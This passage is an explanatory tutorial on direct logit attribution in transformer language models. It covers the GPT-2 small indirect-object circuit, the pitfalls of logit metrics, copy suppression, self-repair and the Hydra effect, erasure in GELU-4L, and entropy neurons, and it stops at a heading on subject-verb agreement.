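Wang and colleagues built their prompts by filling 15 templates with random single-token first names, places and objects. The two names could come in either order. On each prompt they measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object's name minus the logit of the subject's name, for example " Mary" minus " John".

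To write " Mary", the model has to choose a name instead of a word like "the" or "his", and it has to choose the right name. The logit of " Mary" reflects both. Subtracting the logit of " John" removes most of the effect shared by names in general. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a head that raises the logits of all single-token names. The model may well need this head to produce a name at all, but the subtraction removes its contribution because the head doesn't help choose between the two names.

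Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels only what a head adds equally to both. If the head adds 3.0 to " Mary" and 2.6 to " John", a difference of 0.4 remains. A consistent bias toward one name, perhaps because it is more common in the training text, also remains on any single prompt. It mostly averages out over many prompts because the names are drawn at random, so each is the right answer about as often as the wrong one.

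Over 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. At those odds the wrong name would get between 1 and 2%, so about half of the probability must go to other tokens, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports a 99.3% success rate for GPT-2 small on IOI, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The most likely explanation is that the later paper counts an answer as right only if the correct name outranks every other token in the vocabulary, whereas the earlier one requires it to outrank only the other name in the sentence.

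### Direct logit attribution, step by step

The prediction comes from the residual stream at the last token, " to". After the final layer, this stream is

x_final = e + Σ a_ℓh + Σ m_ℓ

where e is the embedding, a_ℓh is the output of head h in layer ℓ, and m_ℓ is the output of the MLP in layer ℓ. For GPT-2 small this makes 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms, leaving aside some bias vectors that are the same on every prompt. The logit difference is

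Δ = z_Mary − z_John = (u_Mary − u_John) · norm(x_final)

GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, and writing it out gives

Δ = (u_Mary − u_John) · [γ ⊙ (x_final − mean(x_final)) / σ] + (u_Mary − u_John) · β

The last term doesn't depend on the text, so call it c. In the first term, hold σ at the value that the model computed on this prompt, as before. The other two steps can move from the stream to the unembedding side. Multiply u_Mary − u_John by γ, entry by entry, and then subtract the average entry from each entry:

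w = γ ⊙ (u_Mary − u_John)
d = w − mean(w)

This works because taking the dot product of w with a centred vector gives the same number as taking the dot product of a centred w with the original vector. The logit difference is now

Δ = (d · x_final) / σ + c

and inserting the sum for x_final gives

Δ = (d · e) / σ + Σ (d · a_ℓh) / σ + Σ (d · m_ℓ) / σ + c

Each term is the direct contribution of one component. It is positive if the component adds more to the " Mary" logit than to the " John" logit, and negative if it adds less. The terms and c sum exactly to the logit difference.

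As an invented example, take a model with four terms, σ = 5 and c = 0:

| Component | d · output | Contribution to Δ | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.5 | +0.5 | 1.65 |
| Head A | 10.0 | +2.0 | 7.39 |
| Head B | −4.0 | −0.8 | 0.45 |
| MLPs | 1.5 | +0.3 | 1.35 |
| Total | 10.0 | 2.0 | 7.39 |

The contributions add up to 2.0, so the odds of " Mary" against " John" are e², or 7.4 to 1. The factors in the last column multiply to the same number. If the two names together have half the probability, " Mary" gets 0.44 and " John" gets 0.06. Head A's contribution equals the total because the other components' contributions cancel out. With everything else unchanged, removing Head B would raise the difference to 2.8 and the odds to 16 to 1.

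A head's output also goes into every later layer, and those layers may respond to it. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the two routes side by side. If a is the head's output and R(a) is what the rest of the network computes after it, then, leaving out normalisation,

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect, so a head that affects the answer entirely by changing where a later head attends will score about zero, however important it is.

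(The term for a head splits further into one part for each position it attends to, which Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use to compare the influence of system and user instructions.)

### The name movers

Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect with an intervention they named path patching. For each IOI prompt they prepared a partner with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", where nobody appears twice and no name is the right answer. They ran the model on both prompts and saved every head's output. Then they ran the original prompt again, replaced one head's output with its output from the three-name prompt, and held all other heads at their original outputs. Any change in the final residual stream therefore came from that head without passing through another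 head. MLPs could still respond to the change, so this "direct effect" is somewhat broader than a term in direct logit attribution.

They did this for every head and averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads in the last layers mattered much. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 raised the difference, because these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

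Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend strongly from the last token to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads. To check, they used 500 prompts to compare each head's attention weight on a name with the dot product of the head's output and that name's unembedding row. The correlation was above 0.81.

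Some of this correlation is built into the architecture, because the more a head attends to "Mary", the more it writes of the vector it computes from that position. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that this vector raises the logit of " Mary". To test whether it does, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

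The dot products in the correlation leave out the final normalisation, so they aren't adjusted for differences in σ between the points on the plot. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of including the normalisation and found similar correlations. They used each name's own logit rather than the difference between the two logits, so the plot shows separately what the heads write towards each name.

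### From the output back to the attention logits

If the name movers copy whatever they attend to, the model's choice depends on why they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". The attention logit for each name compares a query at " to", the last token, with a key at the name. For "Mary", only the query can contain the information that John appears twice, because the key is computed before the second "John" appears in the text.

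Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the path patching with the name movers' queries as the target instead of the final stream. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. When they replaced the effect of all four heads on these queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". From the last token, the four heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They named these heads S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence. The heads' influence on the name movers passes through the name movers' attention logits, so direct logit attribution does not measure it.

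What the S-inhibition heads write could be the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To separate these, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences, took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from them, and inserted these outputs into the original run. In some sentences the outputs pointed to the wrong position, in some to the wrong name, and in others to a random name. The average logit differences were:

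| Name in the heads' output | Position points to John | Position points to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits all six results, with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

Δ ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each variable is 1 if the information it represents is right and −1 if that information is reversed. The name variable can also be 0, for a random name. When both are reversed, the model prefers " John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred " Mary".

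One step earlier in the circuit, the position comes from four heads active at the second "John". Two of them, which Wang and colleagues call duplicate token heads, attend to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John" and rely on two earlier heads that copy information from each token to the next. Changing the position information in the output of these four heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing so in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues did not work out how induction heads, which predict a repeated token in other settings, come to output position information here.

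On this account, the model should do worse if Mary's name also appears twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the drop. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

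### How much of the behaviour the circuit recovers

The full circuit has 26 heads, including some backup name movers that take over when the main ones are removed. It includes each head only at the positions where that head contributes to the task, so it contains 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. To test whether the circuit is enough, Wang and colleagues replaced each head output outside it with that output's average over three-name prompts from the same template. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about who appears twice. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovers 87% of it.

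They left the MLPs in place, though, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The 87% therefore measures how much of the behaviour remains with most of the attention removed, rather than how much 26 heads can produce alone.

High recovery also doesn't mean that the circuit is complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or those that lower the right name's logit, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the larger, 26-head circuit did. For a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the logit difference should fall by about the same amount in both. The larger circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole classes such as the name movers, while the smaller one failed. But when they searched for the sets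 that would make the gap largest, they found gaps of up to 3.09 for the larger circuit, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. Components outside the 26 heads can evidently produce much of the logit difference when some of those heads are removed.

### When metrics disagree

All these results use the logit difference. Other papers measure the right answer's logit alone, its probability or its log probability. An invented example shows how much these metrics can differ. The vocabulary is " Mary", " John" and " the", with logits of 2, 0 and 2, which gives " Mary" a probability of 0.47. The table shows how each metric changes when a component alters the logits in one of four ways.

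| Change | Logit of " Mary" | Logit difference | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to " Mary" | +2 | +2 | +0.62 | +0.40 |
| Adds 2 to both names | +2 | 0 | +0.52 | +0.32 |
| Takes 2 from " John" | 0 | +2 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Adds 2 to all three tokens | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measured by probability, a component that raises both names looks ten times as important as one that lowers " John", although only the second helps to choose between the people. The logit of " Mary" rises by 2 even in the last row, where the model's output doesn't change. Log probability stays the same in that row, but it still rises when a component favours names in general.

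Zhang and Nanda found the same kind of disagreement in GPT-2 small. They changed the second "John" in IOI prompts to "Mary", so that the right answer became " John". They then ran the altered prompt with one head's output copied in from the original prompt, and measured how far the model moved back towards " Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Head 11.10, which lowers the right name's logit, was detected when they measured the effect by logit difference but not when they measured it by probability.

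On the altered prompts, " Mary" had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 but went undetected because the threshold was a drop of about 0.027. In another test, Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which left the original answer with a probability of 0.0005. They then detected neither of the two heads that lower the right answer's logit when they measured probability, but still detected both with the logit difference.

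The metric also affects conclusions about where a model recalls facts. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda swapped a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" for another landmark, then restored MLP outputs at different tokens of the subject. The effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

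The logit difference has its own weakness in such experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an altered prompt usually makes the model confident in the wrong answer, so anything that damages the model will seem to help. Suppose the difference is +3 on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one. A patch that scrambles the model until all tokens get about the same logit moves the difference to 0, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The probability of " Mary", however, would fall almost to zero. They recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra computation.

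Patching can reveal only components that respond to whatever differs between the two prompts, so no metric can make up for a poor choice of prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they detected just one of the three name movers, even using logit difference. Almost every method they tried found all three when they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead.

### Heads that rule out digits in Sudoku

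In IOI, Wang and colleagues compared one pair of tokens. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) used direct logit attribution on many tokens at once in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained an 8-layer transformer on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, written as sequences of moves. Its vocabulary has 729 move tokens, one for each combination of row, column and digit, and a few bookkeeping tokens. The model solved 97.5% of unseen puzzles.

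A move is illegal if the digit already appears in the same row, column or 3×3 box. Kniazev and Fijalkow noticed that many heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one box, or to a group of three rows or columns. They projected each of these heads' outputs at the token that marks the end of the clues onto the unembedding rows of all the moves, and averaged over 6,400 puzzles. For a head that attends to three columns, they compared puzzles where a digit already appeared in one of these columns with puzzles where it didn't. When the digit was in the column, the head lowered the digit's logit in every cell of that column and slightly raised it in the other two columns. Otherwise, the head raised the digit's logit throughout the column. Heads for rows and boxes followed the same pattern.

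If this reading is right, removing such a head should raise the logits of illegal moves, but only in its own region. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages over 1,280 other puzzles. They measured the average change in the logits of illegal moves, both in the head's region and in a region of the same type that the head doesn't specialise in:

| Head removed | Its region | Change in its region | Change in the other region |
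|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

These are changes in single logits, so they could come from a shift in the logits of all 729 moves. The other region serves as a baseline, as " John" does in IOI, because a shift common to all moves would appear in both columns. Subtracting one column from the other gives effects of 1.60, 1.91 and 1.05.

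The ablation is stronger evidence of where each head acts than of what it responds to. A head that lowered the logit of every move in its region, legal or not, could produce the same numbers. The attribution is evidence against this, because the head's effect changed sign depending on whether the digit was already in the region. Later layers could also respond to the ablation, but the agreement in direction means they didn't undo the heads' direct effects. Raising an illegal move's logit may not lead the model to play it if the logits of legal moves are still much higher.

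In the last MLP of the same model, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each become active when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in that cell by nearly the same amount. By this layer, the right digit already leads the other eight in almost 99% of such cases, so the neuron's effect is to make the model fill in this cell now rather than another. Removing the neurons for a cell lowered the right digit's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. Almost all of this effect cancels if one subtracts the logit of a wrong digit in the same cell from that of the right digit, and it appears only when one compares moves in two different cells.

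## When attribution and removal disagree: GPT-2 small and GELU-4L

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output logits. To measure the component's total effect, researchers alter it, usually by ablation, let every later layer recompute, and record the change in the logits. The two effects can differ greatly for the same head on the same prompt.

Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher replaces its output with zeros, the logit falls by only 0.5, because a later head, B, now contributes 1.5 more than before. This can happen in two ways:

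| | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B backs up A: normal run | +2 | 0 | +3 | 5 |
| B backs up A: A removed | 0 | +1.5 | +3 | 4.5 |
| B erases A: normal run | +2 | −1.5 | +3 | 3.5 |
| B erases A: A removed | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |

In the first case, A's whole contribution reaches the output on a normal run, and B compensates only when A is missing. In the second, B cancels most of A's contribution on every run. In both cases, attribution gives A a score of 2, and removing A lowers the output by 0.5, so one has to look at B to tell them apart.

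*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the direct effect of removing a component as the change in the logit when all other components keep their outputs from the normal run. If the removed component's output is replaced with zero and the final normalisation keeps its scale σ, the direct effect is the attribution score with its sign reversed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the gap self-repair:

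self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Here that is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5.

### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7) lowers the correct name's logit in the indirect-object task, so attribution on those prompts makes the head look like a mistake that training failed to remove. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the head improves the model's predictions on average on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training text.

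McDougall and colleagues open with the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" again, since words that have appeared in a text often reappear. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression. In a sample from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, 80% fitted this description.

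They then looked for the mechanism in the head's weights. For the OV circuit, they computed a table like the one for one-layer models:

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

MLP₀(W_E) is the output of the first MLP for each token. It replaces the embedding here because later layers of GPT-2 small rely on it more. The diagonal of the table shows how attending to a token changes that token's own logit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, this logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to the token. On real text, the same was true in 78% of the cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention.

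The QK circuit needs a different table, because the head should attend to a word that the model is about to predict:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

The query side is now a token's unembedding row, which represents a residual stream that already predicts that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the key with the highest attention logit belonged to the same token. The match was much weaker when McDougall and colleagues put MLP₀(W_E) on both sides, which suggests that the head looks for predicted tokens and not for repetitions of the current one. This comparison matters because GPT-2 embeds and unembeds with the same matrix, so the head could have produced the first result just by matching similar vectors.

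To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they stripped it down to copy suppression alone. They kept only what it read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as most probable next. From each of these they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They compared the damage with that from replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

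effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with the stripped-down head) / (KL divergence with the averaged head)

This came to 76.9%. Measured by average change in loss, it was 82%, but measured by average absolute change in loss, it was only 45%. The head worsens almost as many predictions as it improves, and copy suppression accounts poorly for many of the small effects in both directions.

The 76.9% is also not very specific to this head, because the same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads. The procedure keeps the head's real attention weights and only filters them. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the predicted-token directions in the residual stream, they recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after they allowed for related words and fitted a scale and an offset for each token. The evidence is therefore better for what the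 head writes than for why it attends where it does.

Most of the head's influence on the loss goes directly to the output, so its negative attribution score is accurate. The score is negative because the word the head suppresses in the indirect-object task happens to be the right one. Measuring the same head on ordinary text shows that it does not oppose right answers in general.

### What happens when the name movers are gone

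Because of copy suppression, ablating the name movers also underestimates their importance. McDougall and colleagues ablated these heads on indirect-object prompts and measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. A head's share of the self-repair is the change in its contribution divided by the sum of all these changes. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two that lower the correct name's logit, together accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

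Both heads keep the same function. Once the name movers no longer promote " Mary", there is less to suppress, so the two heads attend less to the name and lower its logit less. This is the erasing pattern from the table above.

The backup name movers contribute little on a normal run and start to copy the right name after the ablation. They differ from the suppressing heads in how their queries respond to a name that a name mover has already copied. McDougall and colleagues combined the name movers' OV matrices with the later heads' QK matrices and tested the result on 141 names. A copied name draws more attention from the suppressing heads and less from the backup heads. Ablating the name movers makes the suppressing heads attend less to the name and the backup heads attend more.

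It isn't clear what the backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues tested the obvious candidate, the direction of the copied name's unembedding row. When they removed just that direction from the name movers' output, most backup heads barely changed, so something else in the output must suppress them.

"Backup" may also be a misleading name. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes move names on ordinary text even when nothing is ablated. They also start moving names on indirect-object prompts when their input is replaced with the residual stream that the name movers receive. This suggests that they are ordinary copying heads that are usually inactive because other heads have already copied the name.

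A researcher who looked only at the drop in the logit difference would underrate the name movers. Repeating the attribution for every later head after the ablation, as McDougall and colleagues did, checks for this error.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found the same backup behaviour as in GPT-2 small in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy, and Wang and colleagues had suspected that it caused GPT-2 small's backup heads.

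The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then measured the logit of the model's top token. They had expected removal to lower this logit by at least as much as the layer's attributed contribution, because removal also changes the input to later layers. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less.

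In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit now lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. At that rate, removing a layer with an attribution score of 2 would lower the logit by about 0.6.

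Changes in attention made up more of the response after early removals than after late ones. By layer 23 of 32, the response came almost entirely from MLPs that stopped erasing. A late attention layer may therefore have a high attribution score partly because the score leaves out the MLPs that cancel some of the layer's output on every run.

Rushing and Nanda then studied single heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing a head that had contributed positively to the right answer's logit raised that logit. A figure like 70% therefore can't be assumed to apply to a particular head on a particular prompt.

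A few MLP neurons often account for much of the repair. (A neuron is one of the numbers an MLP computes between its two matrices.) When Rushing and Nanda removed head 30.8 of Llama-7B on the tokens where it contributed most, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the loss in over 40% of cases. Most of these neurons had been erasing before the removal. But the neurons responsible vary between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher can't find the erasing neurons once and subtract them everywhere.

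### Repair by the final normalisation

Some self-repair involves no later head or MLP. In Pythia-160M, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair when they removed last-layer heads.

The cause is the scale σ. A head that contributes strongly to the right answer usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so taking it away makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, σ′, and everything that remains grows:

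Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old σ. Say the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. Almost 40% of the head's contribution seems to have come back, though nothing in the network has taken over its work.

How often this happens depends on the kind of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. σ fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, in 99% when they used the head's average output, and in 100% when they used zeros.

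Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise figure. They had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a stable average, because the results were otherwise too extreme to interpret.

One can test for this kind of repair by running the ablation twice, once with σ free and once with σ frozen at its original value. Any repair that disappears when σ is frozen came from the normalisation. Rushing and Nanda also advise against replacing outputs with zeros, which tends to change the norm of the residual stream most.

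### Erasure in GELU-4L

The heads discussed so far were mostly in the later layers. An early head's output has to persist through many more layers to reach the unembedding, and attribution assumes that it does. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a head for which this assumption is badly wrong.

Their model, GELU-4L, has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and a stream of 512 numbers. The head is 0.2, in the first layer. To follow its output b through the network, they used the projection ratio

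PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

When *a* is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means that the stream contains the head's full output, and 0 means that none of it is left in that direction. When *a* is another component's output, a ratio of −1 means that this component exactly cancels the head's output.

Across 300 samples of training text, the stream's ratio rose to about 1 when head 0.2 wrote its output, stayed there to the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after layer 2's attention. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 (2.2 to 2.7) had consistently negative ratios. Their summed outputs had a median ratio of −0.907, so together they typically removed about 91% of what head 0.2 had written.

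Janiak and colleagues tested whether these heads write in that direction because of head 0.2. They subtracted head 0.2's output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their values, without changing the heads' attention weights. This raised the stream's ratio after layer 2 attention from 0.12 to 0.91. The six heads therefore take in head 0.2's output through their OV circuits and write back its negative.

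A model may do this to free up space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suggested that because so many components share the stream, some might clear information that later layers no longer need. Janiak and colleagues give good evidence that this clearing happens, but they don't show what the model gains from it.

Attribution lists head 0.2 and the six heads that erase its output as separate contributions. Janiak and colleagues computed both contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens, at every position in 30 samples of training text. For the six heads, they counted only the part derived from head 0.2's output. For each unit that head 0.2 appeared to add, the six heads removed 0.61 on average, and the correlation between the two contributions was −0.70. Some of the remaining 0.39 may be a real contribution, though there are signs that later layers remove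 more.

They then built prompts to exploit the problem. They looked for tokens whose unembedding rows point in the same direction as head 0.2's usual output, and wrote texts in which those tokens come next:

| Prompt | Top token | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | " bottom" | " top" | 1.07 |
| I went to university at Michigan | " State" | " University" | 1.89 |
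| The first method definition in a Python class | " __" | " get" | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | " Church" | " church" | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, attribution gives head 0.2 substantial credit for the top token. Janiak and colleagues checked this by replacing the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, 300 times per prompt. The head's score hardly changed, while the scores of other high-scoring heads changed a great deal under the same test. Head 0.2 favours " bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard, so its preference can't come from information in the prompt that makes " bottom" fit.

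The evidence that later components remove a head's output comes from the projection ratios, not from the input test. A head that pushed towards " bottom" on every text would be useless for choosing between words, but its push would still be part of the logit if no later component removed it. Because Janiak and colleagues chose the tokens to produce high scores, the four prompts show that attribution can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

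"An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution: Memory Management in GELU-4L" recommends combining attribution with activation patching, and averaging over prompts with different right answers so that constant contributions to the logits cancel out. The indirect-object experiments in GPT-2 small already averaged this way by drawing the names at random. The name mover heads are also in layers 9 and 10 of 12, which leaves few later layers that could erase their output.

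### Adjacent layers in larger models

One small model can't show how common erasure is. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in seven families of open models. They measured the cosine similarity between everything one layer adds to the stream and what the next layer adds, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. A cosine of 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative cosine means the second partly reverses the first.

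In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The pattern appeared mostly in the first two thirds of the network. These values are far from chance, since the cosine of two random vectors of 4,096 numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other in this way. GPT-2 and Phi didn't have the pattern, perhaps because their design includes dropout, so it can't explain self-repair in GPT-2 small.

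When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up or down in the next layer's input, the next layer's opposition to it grew or shrank roughly in proportion. In OLMo 7B, this opposition developed during training. It was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and visible at 21%.

If both layers write vectors of the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first, much less than the 91% in GELU-4L. But the removal is selective. Patrawala and colleagues used the second layer's Jacobian to examine the directions the first layer wrote to most strongly. Many had eigenvalues close to −1, so the second layer cancels them almost completely. Another group had eigenvalues around 0.5, so the second layer adds to them. They suggest that one layer writes several possible readings of a token and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

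They didn't measure output logits, so the effect on attribution is inferred. In these models, the attribution score of a component in the first two thirds of the network could include contributions from directions that the next layer deletes. Measuring the projection ratio would show whether it does.

### Neurons that act through the scale

Attribution almost completely misses the main effect of some neurons in the last MLP. It should be most reliable in the last layer, because no later layer can erase or replace what the components there write.

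Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, whose output weights are unusually large despite weight decay. These neurons presumably do something useful, yet multiplying their output weights by the unembedding gives nearly the same small logit change for every token.

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the unembedding into independent directions and measure how strongly each one affects the logits. The strength drops almost to zero at around direction 755, so about a dozen directions have practically no direct influence on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions.

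Their output still adds to the length of the stream. Suppose the part of the stream visible to the unembedding has length 4, and a neuron adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The total length becomes √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the final normalisation divides by a number 25% larger and every logit shrinks by a fifth (apart from constants). Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 3.2, 1.6 and 0, and the top token's probability falls from 0.867 to about 0.80. The neuron lowers the model's confidence but leaves the order of the tokens the same. It also shrinks the logit difference between the top two tokens from 2 to 1.6, even though its attribution score for that difference is zero.

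Stolfo and colleagues made the error visible by ablating neurons with and without the normalisation. They set a neuron to its average value over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the absolute change in loss, first with σ free to change and then with σ frozen. The first is the total effect and the second the direct effect, and

1 − direct effect / total effect

is the fraction that acts through the scale. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B too.

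Neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 small has one of the largest effects. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of text and studied the second copy, where induction heads make the model very confident about the next token. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore lowers the model's confidence during repetition. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and reduces the loss when the model is confident and wrong.

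They also found that forcing induction head 5.1 to attend only to the first token of the text made the neuron much less active. Doing the same to heads 5.5 and 6.9 as well brought the neuron's activity close to its level before the repetition. The induction heads therefore raise the logit of the repeated token directly, and also lower the model's confidence in that token through this neuron. The heads' attribution scores include only the direct effect.

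### What attribution can still establish

For a single run with σ fixed, the scores still add up exactly to the logit. They show which components wrote the parts of the final stream that favour one token over another. A score near zero means the component did not write towards the token directly, though it may have affected the logit through other components or the scale. The scores do not show whether the model needs a component or whether the component used the prompt.

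The scores are easier to interpret for late heads than early ones because fewer layers remain to cancel what the heads write. A constant push like that of head 0.2 can't explain a score that changes with the relevant part of the prompt, as the Sudoku heads' scores did when a digit was already in their region.

Attribution is also the best tool for finding out why a removal cost so little. Every change in the logits reaches the output through what some component writes to the stream or through the final scale. So one can compute the scores before and after an ablation and split the total effect:

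change in the logit = change in the removed head's score + changes in all later scores + effect of the new σ

In the example at the start, the split is −0.5 = −2 + 1.5 + 0. The 1.5 comes from head B, and B's score on the normal run shows whether B was a backup or an eraser. Rushing and Nanda used this split to estimate how much of the repair came from normalisation, and McGrath and colleagues used a similar comparison to locate the Hydra effect.

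Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for the narrower task of finding which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if later layers compensate for much of their removal. Mistakes are most likely with borderline heads, which a search may wrongly include or leave out if later layers compensate more for some than for others.

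## Following a logit back to the input words

Direct logit attribution identifies the last components to write towards a token. If a name mover head raises the logit for " Mary", its score doesn't show which words in the prompt supplied what it wrote. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the name movers with a new set of patching experiments for each step. The methods in this section instead use algebra on the values from one run of the model, dividing the output logit repeatedly until they reach the words of the prompt.

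### Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2

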